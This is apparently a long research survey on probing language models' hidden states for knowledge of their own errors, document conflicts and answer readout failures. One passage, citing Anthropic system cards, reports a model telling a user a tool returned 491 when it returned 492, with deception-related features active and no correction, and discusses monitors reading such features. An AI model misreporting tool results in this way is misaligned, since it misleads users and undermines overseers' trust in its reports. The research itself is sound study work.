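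The probe, a small neural network, classified statements on a topic left out of its training. With Llama 2 7B at its best layer, accuracy on the original statements for the five topics was about 83%. On the new statements, it was 74% for probes trained on the original set and 77% for probes trained on the new set. For OPT-6.7B, accuracy fell from about 72% to 65%. The earlier finding therefore partly holds, and the probe does more than detect improbable sentences. The drop varied by topic. For Llama 2, accuracy stayed at around 90% on statements about cities but fell from about 78% to about 60% on statements about animals, though the new set had only 116 animal statements.

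The other test used statements the models had written. Servedio and colleagues asked each model every question in part of TriviaQA ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only the questions the model got right about half the time. Even when trained on such data, the probes averaged between 55% and 59% accuracy across layers, which is close to guessing.

This selection makes the test stricter because every remaining question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so recognising the question doesn't help. The probe has to tell right answers from wrong ones on questions the model answers inconsistently, and on these two older models it could barely do so. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did rank answers to the same question, but they trained it for that purpose and chose correct training answers that the model gave by default.

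### Recognising hard questions

Most datasets for error probes have one answer per question. The pooled AUROC then has no within-question part at all, and a probe can score well just by recognising hard questions. (For agents, which attempt long tasks of very different difficulty, the same confound is at least as serious.)

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. For 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each solution's correctness from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This predictor uses no text from the question or the solution, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Published probes on reasoning models score between 0.79 and 0.95.

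Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. On 128 problems with eight solutions each, it reached an AUROC of 0.849, close to the original result. Bulut next compared only solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures among 256 solutions each. The AUROC fell to 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning. A probe trained to compare solutions to the same problem did slightly better, reaching at most 0.556. Most of that signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed, and in two of them the failed solutions were several times shorter than the successful ones.

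These results concern the first tokens of a solution, where there may be little for a probe to detect. Bulut predicts that the figures of Zhang and colleagues, who probed intermediate answers later in the reasoning, would also shrink substantially under the same comparison, but has not tested this.

Some of what looks like self-knowledge may also be available from the text of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes on the hidden state at the prompt's last token with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, the hidden states improved accuracy by 2.4 points, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of trivia, they improved it by 21 to 25 points. The Llama probe also kept most of its advantage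 over guessing on other datasets, unlike the probes Orgad and colleagues tested. Llama's hidden states clearly contain more than the wording of the question, but the extra information could still be familiarity, because a classifier that uses only the words cannot detect which names appeared often in the model's training data.

### Two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controlled for length, token confidence and difficulty in one experiment. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and sends each token through the same 48 layers four times, so a probe can read its hidden states on every pass. Kirin gave it synthetic logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge true, false or unknown, and sampled four answers to each. The probe read the states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of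 the answer. Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Because the probe read the same number of tokens from every answer, it could not use answer length as a clue.

On the first 599 puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, meaning the average and lowest log-probabilities of the 48 tokens, gave 0.515. But the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof gave 0.686 without any hidden states. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each question to the baseline:

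| Predictor on the harder puzzles | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Hidden states added 0.153 over a baseline of token confidence alone, but only 0.053 when the baseline also included the question features. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no real gain.

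Part of the probe's signal remained when the question was held fixed, and difficulty cannot explain that part. Among 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

Across all 237 such pairs in the second set, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It seems to have picked up signs that the model was about to answer too early, which fits the short failures in Bulut's data. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same visible text did about as well on these pairs, so the signal was not confined to the hidden states. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on another version of the model, neither distinguishable from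 chance. The within-question signal is therefore well supported only for one model on one kind of puzzle.

### What a recall signal is good for

Defenders of these probes can reply that detecting guesses is useful even if the probes do not detect falsehood. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, and the probe detected these with an AUROC of 0.93. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) cites earlier work that used entity familiarity to flag invented names while the model was writing long texts. Difficulty signals are useful too, because a system can use them to pass hard questions to a stronger model or use more computation on them. Bulut accepts such uses.

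This is a good defence of the tool, but it doesn't show that the hidden states are needed. Page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, and the answer's probability gave 0.86. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes built for one model, which suggests that models have little private information about their own correctness. The share of guesses also depends on what people ask. Cheang and colleagues drew many obscure people from Wikidata. Users probably ask more about famous people, for whom associated errors are more common.

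### Errors that stay invisible

If a probe tracks difficulty, it misses mistakes on easy questions and flags correct answers to hard ones as wrong. If it tracks familiarity, it misses wrong answers about well-known subjects. If it tracks haste, as Kirin's may, it misses errors the model reaches slowly.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately induced errors caused by familiarity. They trained small models on biographies of fictional people in which a surname determined an attribute, such as a birthplace, with probability ρ and was otherwise unrelated to it. At ρ = 0, some detectors reliably identified made-up answers. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all of them got much worse, including linear probes. A strong correlation leads the model to answer confidently even about a person absent from its training data. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in two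 larger models on real questions, where they measured association by how often the entities in the question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Most detectors were barely better than guessing where the association was strongest.

In some of these cases the model has the information it needs. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. Asked to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, the model picks Clapton, whom the All-Stars clue rules out. On questions about scientists where a separate check showed that the model knew the relevant facts, a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's reached an AUROC of 0.671. Tong and colleagues reached 0.910 by removing influential keywords and measuring how the model's preference between the two candidates changed. Removing the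 misleading keyword behind a wrong answer often revealed a preference for the right one, while removing the decisive keyword behind a right answer tended to leave the model unsure. An error that is hard to detect from a single hidden state can therefore still show up in how the model responds to a changed question.

That method has much less information to use when the model has learned a falsehood. If its training data repeatedly gave the wrong birthplace for someone, the model recalls it just as it would recall the right one, with no competing answer to uncover. Tong and colleagues call this wrong knowledge and attribute 47.6% of the errors on TriviaQA to it. The probe nevertheless reached 0.840 on that dataset. If wrong-knowledge errors had been indistinguishable from correct answers, even perfect detection of all other errors would have given only 0.476 × 0.5 + 0.524 × 1 = 0.76. Either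 the label also covers other kinds of error, or the probe used indirect cues, such as topics the model often gets wrong.

Such cues can lower trust in an answer, but only a source outside the model can show that a particular learned claim is false. When Tong and colleagues gave a fact-checking model full profiles of the scientists, it compared the two candidate answers with an AUROC of 0.987, versus 0.657 for the hidden-state probe on the same questions.

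## Where is the signal lost on the way to the answer?

A model can work out the right answer and still output the wrong one. To output the right one, it has to turn its hidden state into scores for possible words, and the right word has to score highest. If the model also checks its work, the result must be available at the layer where the check runs. Researchers have found failures at each of these points, and these failures need different repairs.

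### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues asked small models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, allowing only YES or NO as answers. They began with 600 short proofs, made from 30 logical structures worded for 20 topics each. They paired every true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation, so YES was the correct answer to half of the 1,200 questions. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of them, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

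A linear probe on layer 18 of the same model separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues tested it only on logical structures left out of its training. Part of its signal came from the conclusions alone, since a negated sentence can sound odd even without the premises. A probe on states computed without the premises still reached 0.817. But when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, removing the premises cut the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model had computed something about whether the conclusion followed.

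That information also reached the output scores. The logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe or training. However, all 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. For example, with hypothetical margins of 3.3 for a valid conclusion and 2.6 for an invalid one, the model would rank them correctly but answer YES to both, because both margins are positive.

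The repair is to answer YES only if the margin exceeds a different threshold τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The best value was about 2.93.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 50.0% |
| Margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning | 90.2% |
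| Probe on the hidden state | 89.8% |

Worked examples had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mostly corrected the model's tendency to say YES and taught it little logic. Written reasoning did better than any threshold could, probably because the extra tokens let the model compute more.

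The offset depends heavily on how the question is worded. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93) and was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The AUROC of the margin varied much less. A threshold fitted on one phrasing therefore carries over only partly to another.

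The repair therefore requires either labelled examples for each prompt or a batch of questions in which the share of valid conclusions is known, so a user with a single question can't apply it. In the experiment, half the conclusions were valid, and subtracting the median margin worked as well as fitting τ.

The habit of saying YES does not seem to come from training models to be agreeable. Before that training, Qwen3-0.6B already had a mean margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the corresponding 4B model had almost no offset.

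### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues generalise this into a diagnostic test for a model whose answers carry no information. The test compares the margin's AUROC with a probe's.

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | The scores rank the cases well, but an offset puts them all on one side of the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | The hidden state contains the verdict, but the direction that produces the answer misses it |
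| Absent | Low | Low | A linear probe finds no verdict beyond what the scores already contain |

By this test, Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated and slightly concealed, because the probe's AUROC is 0.076 higher than the margin's. Villuri and colleagues call the concealed part real but thin. It looks larger when measured by error rate, which is 19% for the margin with its fitted threshold and about 10% for the probe. Some of that difference may come from the probe's training on labelled proofs, since only one number was fitted for the margin.

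The gap nearly closes in larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its scores contained the information, but it failed to follow the format. Probes still add a little at these sizes. Of the 82 questions the 4B model got wrong, the probe got about 52 (63%) right. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly.

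A second task tested whether the method finds hidden verdicts where none exist. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct. For paths of four to six steps, the margin reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the small model had hardly computed an answer. For two or three steps, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the model had partly computed the position, but much of that information was missing from its scores.

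A model can also mix up which answer label means what. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" if it was not, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which is almost perfectly reversed. The model distinguished supported from unsupported conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each. Reversing its answers would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

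*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) sets out a similar comparison for models that answer multiple-choice questions about audio, using the printed token, the scores of the four options and the hidden state from the same step. Such a comparison can only locate losses at the very end of the process. If the model never extracted the relevant sound from the recording, all three would be uninformative and would not show where the information was lost.

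The distinction between miscalibrated and concealed verdicts also affects how to read earlier results. In the smoking example from the first section, Ding and Zhang measure the gap as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own Yes/No probabilities. They count the supported answer as encoded only if the probe gives the opposite answer when the question's causal direction is reversed, and if control directions perform at chance. These are good conditions on the probe, but they don't test the model's Yes/No threshold. A model strongly biased towards "No" would show a large gap even if its probabilities ranked the questions perfectly. A constant offset doesn't affect the measure of hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use in *Inside-Out*, because that measure depends only on the order of the scores within a question.

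Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, give an account closer to concealment. They identify one set of directions in the residual stream that indicates which option is likely to be correct, and another that indicates which option the model is likely to choose. Across eight benchmarks, they found that the further apart these are, the larger the gap between probe and answer. Their method, KAPPA, changes each hidden state so that its coordinates along the second set match those along the first, while disturbing other directions as little as possible. It consistently reduced the gap and improved accuracy. But overwriting those coordinates would also remove any constant preference for some options, so the improvement does not show how much of the gap came from misaligned directions and how much from such a preference.

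### When the wording gives the answer away

Most probing studies let the model write its answer freely, which adds a different problem. Villuri and colleagues, who also had their models write conclusions rather than judge them, compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

For the 4B model, two language models graded the answers. The ten features predicted correctness on new structures with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the hidden states. Combining the two did not improve on the features alone. The features worked well because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could often see that something was wrong without knowing any logic.

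The grading method also mattered. When Villuri and colleagues marked answers as correct if they contained enough of the right keywords, 15.7% passed, compared with 5.5% under strict grading. Keyword labels depend partly on the answer's wording, so any probe that picks up the wording will predict them, even on new structures. With these labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the ten features 0.870. A study that used only keyword labels and a probe would have reported a strong internal signal of correctness.

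This shows that a probe's success when models write freely isn't enough to establish private knowledge, though hidden states may still be informative there. The problem is probably smaller when wrong answers are as fluent and complete as right ones. In a trivia dataset, for example, "Hartford" and "New Haven" differ little in format, so a ten-feature classifier of this kind would have less to use.

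### A check that runs too early

A better threshold can't help if the model never makes the comparison the question requires. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this problem in simple arithmetic. They showed four small models short solutions to word problems (for example, 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples) and asked whether the reasoning was valid. Each test paired a correct solution with one that had a wrong number in the equation, the final sentence, or both, and the model had to judge both solutions correctly.

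| Model | Error in equation | Error in final sentence | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The models therefore mostly accepted a solution in which 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane has 16 apples. But all four always predicted the correct sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

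Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each connection between parts of a model affects its judgment. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' behaviour on a given template. Many of these connections ran through a few attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. One head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B attends strongly from a digit in the final sentence to the digit in the equation when the two match. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this consistency heads. They compare the two numbers in the text, so they respond to a match even when both numbers are wrong.

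They tested this by running solutions with the same error in both places, while replacing these heads' attention patterns with patterns from solutions whose numbers disagreed. Changing two to six heads, depending on the model, substantially improved error detection in all four models. This is good evidence that the heads can control the verdict, although they also multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three, so the heads' normal influence may be smaller. The patched model rejects the solution because its heads behave as if the two numbers differed, and it still doesn't check the sum.

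The correct sum does appear in the hidden states, but too late for the consistency check to use it. A probe could read the sum reliably only in the higher layers, while the consistency heads of Qwen2.5 1.5B are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. Attention in layer 12 can use only what earlier tokens contained after layer 11, so the check cannot use a sum that the model finishes around layer 22, even when the check happens many tokens later.

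Bertolazzi and colleagues then moved the sum to an earlier layer, where the check could use it. They took the hidden state after layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum, where the model is about to predict the second digit, and added it to the layer 1 state at the second digit. Every sum in the data begins with 1, so the second digit is the one that can be wrong. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, this raised accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 points and did little harm to accuracy on errors in the equation alone.

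The gain was much smaller for Llama. Phi-3 Mini fits the explanation better, because it caught the most repeated errors without any intervention and the probe got the most information about the sum from its middle layers. But the evidence is limited to four small models and sums of two single digits, and larger models may finish such sums early enough to check them.

This failure does not fit fully into any of the three regimes. A probe can find the correct sum, but the model also has to compare that sum with the stated answer. If it never does, a linear probe for "valid" may find nothing, and the diagnostic test would return "absent". Villuri and colleagues predict that no repair works in that case. The result of adding the layer-22 state suggests that one can, because a model can represent both the correct sum and the stated answer without having compared them.

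### The right word loses to a competitor

Sometimes the answer is in the prompt, and the model has only to copy it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, wrote prompts that assign "apple" to KEY1, continue with several hundred tokens of filler, assign "banana" to KEY2, continue with more filler, and then ask for KEY1. The filler also repeated the competing word twelve times. They divided the errors using two margins:

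gate margin = highest score of any candidate word − highest score of any other token

value margin = score of the right word − highest score of any wrong candidate

When the gate margin is negative, the model prints something other than a candidate, such as punctuation. Karim and colleagues call this a gating error. The 8B model that replied with neither YES nor NO failed in a similar way. When the gate margin is positive but the value margin is negative, the model prints a wrong candidate, which they call a binding error.

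One study trained a linear probe on the final-layer state of Qwen2.5-3B to predict the right word, then measured its accuracy on binding errors. In a harder version of the task, the prompt assigned three values in turn to one key, and the model had to return the first.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
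| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Random guessing among the about 50 candidate words would give 2%. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the right word and fails to route it to the output. But 2% is a lenient baseline. A probe that detected only which words the prompt had assigned, and picked one of them at random, would be right half the time with two keys and a third of the time with three values. Only the 73.9% is clearly above these rates, and it shows that in one setting the final state usually indicates which word belongs to the key. The lower figures may show only that the right word left some trace.

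This case looks like what Villuri and colleagues call "concealed." The model computes its scores as weighted sums of the same final hidden state that the probe reads, and a different set of weights recovers the right word. A fixed offset is an unlikely explanation because the competing word varies from prompt to prompt.

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to look for where the answer goes wrong. They ran each prompt once with harmless random filler and once with the misleading filler, then copied the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second. Copying the attention output of a single late layer recovered up to 18% of the lost margin in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 36% in Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that the misleading filler mainly disrupts how attention retrieves the right word.

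They also conclude that the last MLP layers corrupt the answer, which is harder to accept. Replacing the last MLP's output in the failing run with its output from the successful run lowered Qwen's margin for the right word. If that MLP had been corrupting the answer, the replacement should have raised the margin.

Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct out of 400, with two keys and 1,024 tokens of filler. But this repair puts a fresh copy of the answer close to the question, so it shows that the model can copy a nearby word, not whether the distant one was still in its hidden state. The repair failed for Llama 3.2 3B on the first-value task with 2,048 tokens, where accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3% because the model had stopped printing candidate words.

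### Conflicts that reach the text

In the experiments so far, the reply gives no sign that the model also held a better answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the opposite, a conflict that takes over the model's written reasoning. While working on a problem about the area of a triangle during training, the model repeatedly calculated that the answer was 24 but alternated between stating 24 and 48. It wrote in capital letters that it kept typing 48, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally answered 48. Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing".

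The correct answer was 24, but the training label was wrong, and the model had received higher rewards for 48. Anthropic traced the "48" with an attribution graph, which shows how internal features influence one another and the output. A feature here is a pattern of activity that tends to occur with a recognisable concept. The graph led back to a feature that promotes saying "48" and was already active while the model read the problem.

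Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe hidden states in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. This evidence comes from one transcript, and an oracle's descriptions may be inaccurate, but both methods suggest that the model had memorised 48 as the problem's answer and computed 24 by reasoning.

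Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, shows that wrong labels are only part of the explanation. Thrashing also occurred with variable names in code, where the model seems to have memorised a common sequence. Thrashing appeared in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovered. In 40 examples, representations of stubbornness and outrage became more active when the model first wrote the wrong answer and less active when it stopped thrashing, although the angry text itself could account for much of the later activity.

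The model seems able to detect the mistake because it has already written it. Once "48" is in the text, later tokens can attend to both it and the derivation of 24, so the model can compare the two. A model that has to answer with a single word cannot make this comparison.

Even with room to continue, the model may not mention the conflict. In another case from the Opus 4.6 tests, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct result was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic found that the output was influenced by both the tool's result and an answer the model had computed earlier, while reading the question, and that the earlier answer had the stronger influence. (A later section describes how an agent's own notes can have a similar late influence.) After the model wrote "491", features related to mistakes and deception became active, but the reply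 contained no correction. A monitor that read those features could have raised an alarm, but only after the model had made the false statement.

### What would repair each failure

These accounts make different predictions about what will help:

| What went wrong | What should help | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is misplaced | A new threshold, or worked examples | Giving the model more information |
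| The output direction misses the verdict | Reading the hidden state with a probe, or changing it | A new threshold |
| The check runs before the result is ready | Making the result available to earlier layers | A new threshold |
| A competing word outscores the right one | Restating the right value near the question | A fixed offset for each word |
| The model has memorised a wrong answer | Correcting the training labels | Deriving the right answer again |

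Written reasoning should help with several of these. If a model writes out that 5 + 8 = 13 before it judges a solution, the sum returns to the first layer as text, and every layer can use it. This may be part of why reasoning took Qwen3-0.6B to 90.2%, above what a threshold could achieve. Answer thrashing is the exception, because the model had written the right answer several times and still printed the wrong one.

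The accounts also offer different explanations for the same errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 1.5B strongly tended to call faulty solutions "valid". Their test counts a pair of solutions as a failure whenever the model calls both valid, even if its score for "invalid" was consistently higher for the faulty one. If it was, some of the models' failures to detect repeated errors come from a misplaced threshold, and adjusting that threshold would reduce them. If the models instead compute the correct sum too late to affect the verdict, the "invalid" score should rank the two solutions no better than chance. Measuring the AUROC of that ranking would take only the output scores that the models already produce.

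## Do models register text that contradicts their knowledge?

A prompt can contradict a model's parametric knowledge, as in "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", or contradict itself, as when two documents give 1931 and 1937 as the year a bridge opened. Both kinds of contradiction matter for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

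### Documents that disagree

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested whether a probe can tell, before a model answers, if the retrieved documents are good enough to answer from. They took 2,391 questions from three standard datasets, each with a document that contains the answer, and built three sets of five documents per question:

| Label | Documents |
|---|---|
| Answer | The supporting document and four distractors from a keyword search |
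| Refuse | Five distractors |
| Conflict | The supporting document, a copy of it with a different answer, and three distractors |

The experiment also replaced the real answers with made-up ones throughout, so that models could not rely on memory. Without any documents, the 16 models did about as well as they would have by guessing. The experiment therefore tests conflict within the input.

The probe was a logistic regression with three outputs, applied to the last token of the prompt at a single layer, usually near the middle of the model. Its accuracy on new questions was 69% for the smallest model, which has 90 million parameters, and 91% for two Qwen3.5 models, compared with 33% for guessing.

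Huq and colleagues compared this with four prompts that told the model to refuse or to report a conflict where appropriate. For ten of the 16 models, even the best prompt gave at most 36% accuracy. Small models, and models without instruction tuning, tended to answer every question, whatever the documents contained. Larger instruction-tuned models did refuse, but they often refused when the documents were sufficient, and they missed many conflicts. The figures for two of them, averaged over the four prompts, were:

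| Correct label | OLMo 3.1 32B, prompts | OLMo 3.1 32B, probe | gpt-oss-20b, prompts | gpt-oss-20b, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 41% | 86% | 66% | 69% |
| Refuse | 97% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Conflict | 44% | 90% | 58% | 84% |

The most harmful mistake is to treat insufficient or contradictory documents as answerable. Huq and colleagues report that the probe made this mistake up to 75% less often than the strongest prompt. In three models that they examined more closely, the rate was 63% to 71% lower than with the average prompt. In Qwen3 4B, for example, it fell from 28% to 8%.

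Some of this gap reflects how well the models follow instructions. Several, including both Qwen3.5 models at 91%, had no instruction tuning. The scoring also counted a refusal or a reported conflict only if the reply contained a matching phrase. gpt-oss-20b, the only model that wrote out its reasoning first, reached 82% overall with its best prompt, the same as its probe.

To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, Huq and colleagues patched activations at the probe's layer in 100 pairs of prompts with different labels. When they copied a Refuse or Conflict state into an Answer prompt, the predictions from later layers matched the copied state more than 70% of the time in instruction-tuned models. This is weak evidence that the model uses this information, because the patch replaces the same activations the probe reads, and the residual stream carries them to later layers.

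Huq and colleagues also let the models write replies after the patch. Between 63% and 83% of the replies differed substantially in wording from the originals. But a whole hidden state from another prompt also carries information about that prompt's question, which could change the reply by itself. They conclude that the signal can influence the text but does not fully explain it.

### Conflict or repetition

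The probe passed several checks. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 36% accuracy, so no particular words reveal the labels. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 33%. When Huq and colleagues translated the documents of 60 examples into another language and back, which changes the phrasing but mostly keeps the meaning, probes for two models were still 83% and 80% accurate.

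None of these checks rules out the most obvious cue, which is repetition. Only the Conflict sets contain two nearly identical documents, and attention is good at matching repeated text, so a probe could recognise these sets even if the model never compares the two answers. Word counts are a poor test for this because no single word marks a repeated document. Translation doesn't remove the cue either, because both copies still have almost the same content. Huq and colleagues report no sets in which the two copies give the same answer. A probe that detects conflict should label such a set Answer, while one that detects repetition would label it Conflict.

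Four of the probes reached 84% to 92% accuracy on RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples. But RAGTruth has no labels for conflicting documents, so this tests only whether the probes recognise insufficient evidence. Their macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so the high accuracy probably comes largely from the more common class.

The evidence for the Refuse label is older and somewhat stronger. In a 2023 study of unanswerable questions, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a probe for each combination of three models and three datasets, and all nine reached an F1 above 75. Probes on the first layer, where the states hold little more than the token itself, scored below 50. Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the others but still beat the first-layer probes, which suggests that they had learned more than features specific to their training dataset.

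Slobodkin and colleagues also found that a hint often made the model's answers match the probe's results. When they told Flan-UL2 that a question might be unanswerable, its F1 on questions from Google users rose from 13.8 to 83.9, compared with 87.3 for the probe without the hint. The hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by about 7% on average, a milder version of the excessive refusals in the newer models. Many of the models that Huq and colleagues tested did not respond to such instructions. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

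### Passages that contradict memory

Researchers studying conflicts with parametric knowledge must first find out what the model answers from memory. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Llama 3 8B answered each question without any document. It then received a passage that either supported this answer or gave a different one, and a probe at the last token of the prompt had to tell the two cases apart.

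In the earliest layers, the probe did no better than guessing. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32, and then fell slightly. We would expect this if the model had to recall the fact before its hidden states could reflect that the text contradicts it.

A second probe used only the conflicting passages and could often predict, before the model answered, whether it would follow the passage or its memory. The probe's predictions improved until layer 16, a little later than the conflict probe's. The states between layers 20 and 30 also differed when the model went on to follow the passage, with a few entries much larger than the rest.

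In a companion study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) tried to change whether a model follows the text or its memorised knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. They picked the features that best predicted which source the model would follow, then removed those associated with one source and added those associated with the other. Without intervention, three models gave their memorised answer to between 17% and 27% of the questions where the text contradicted it. The edits controlled this choice about 10% better than earlier steering methods, and for Llama 3 8B they worked at layers 13 to 16, around the peak of the conflict signal. This shows that states in these layers influence the choice, but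 not that the model uses the conflict signal to make it, since Zhao and colleagues selected features that predicted which source the model would follow, not whether there was a conflict.

These conflict probes are also confounded, because the main dataset makes conflicting passages by swapping the answer for another name, so the conflicting passages are also the edited ones. If "Rome" replaces "Paris" in a passage about France's capital, the new name is an unlikely word (input surprise, covered in the next section) and may not fit the surrounding sentences. A probe could detect either of these even if the model had never learned that Paris is the capital.

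Models sometimes lack the knowledge that a false text is meant to contradict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested what 31 models could recall without any conflicting text. All the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the data. A false author therefore can't contradict anything these models know, and they aren't overriding a memory when they repeat it. Such facts would make a useful control, because a probe that detects true conflict should stay low on them, while a probe that detects edited text would not. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related objection, that counterfactual prompts mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolved the conflict.

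Another solution is to avoid edited passages. Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) started from questions with two or more acceptable answers, each supported by a real passage. They checked which answer a model consistently preferred and counted passages supporting any other answer as plausible contradictions. The same passage can thus support one model's belief and contradict another's, so the label cannot be determined from the text alone. They used this data to study what models answer, but it would suit probes just as well.

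### Context heads and memory heads

Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that particular attention heads determine whether a model's output follows its training or the prompt when the two conflict. In their account, memory heads promote information learned in training, context heads promote information in the prompt, and removing heads of one type makes the output follow the other source. Later researchers have kept the idea that attention heads affect which source the model follows, but not the fixed division into memory heads and context heads.

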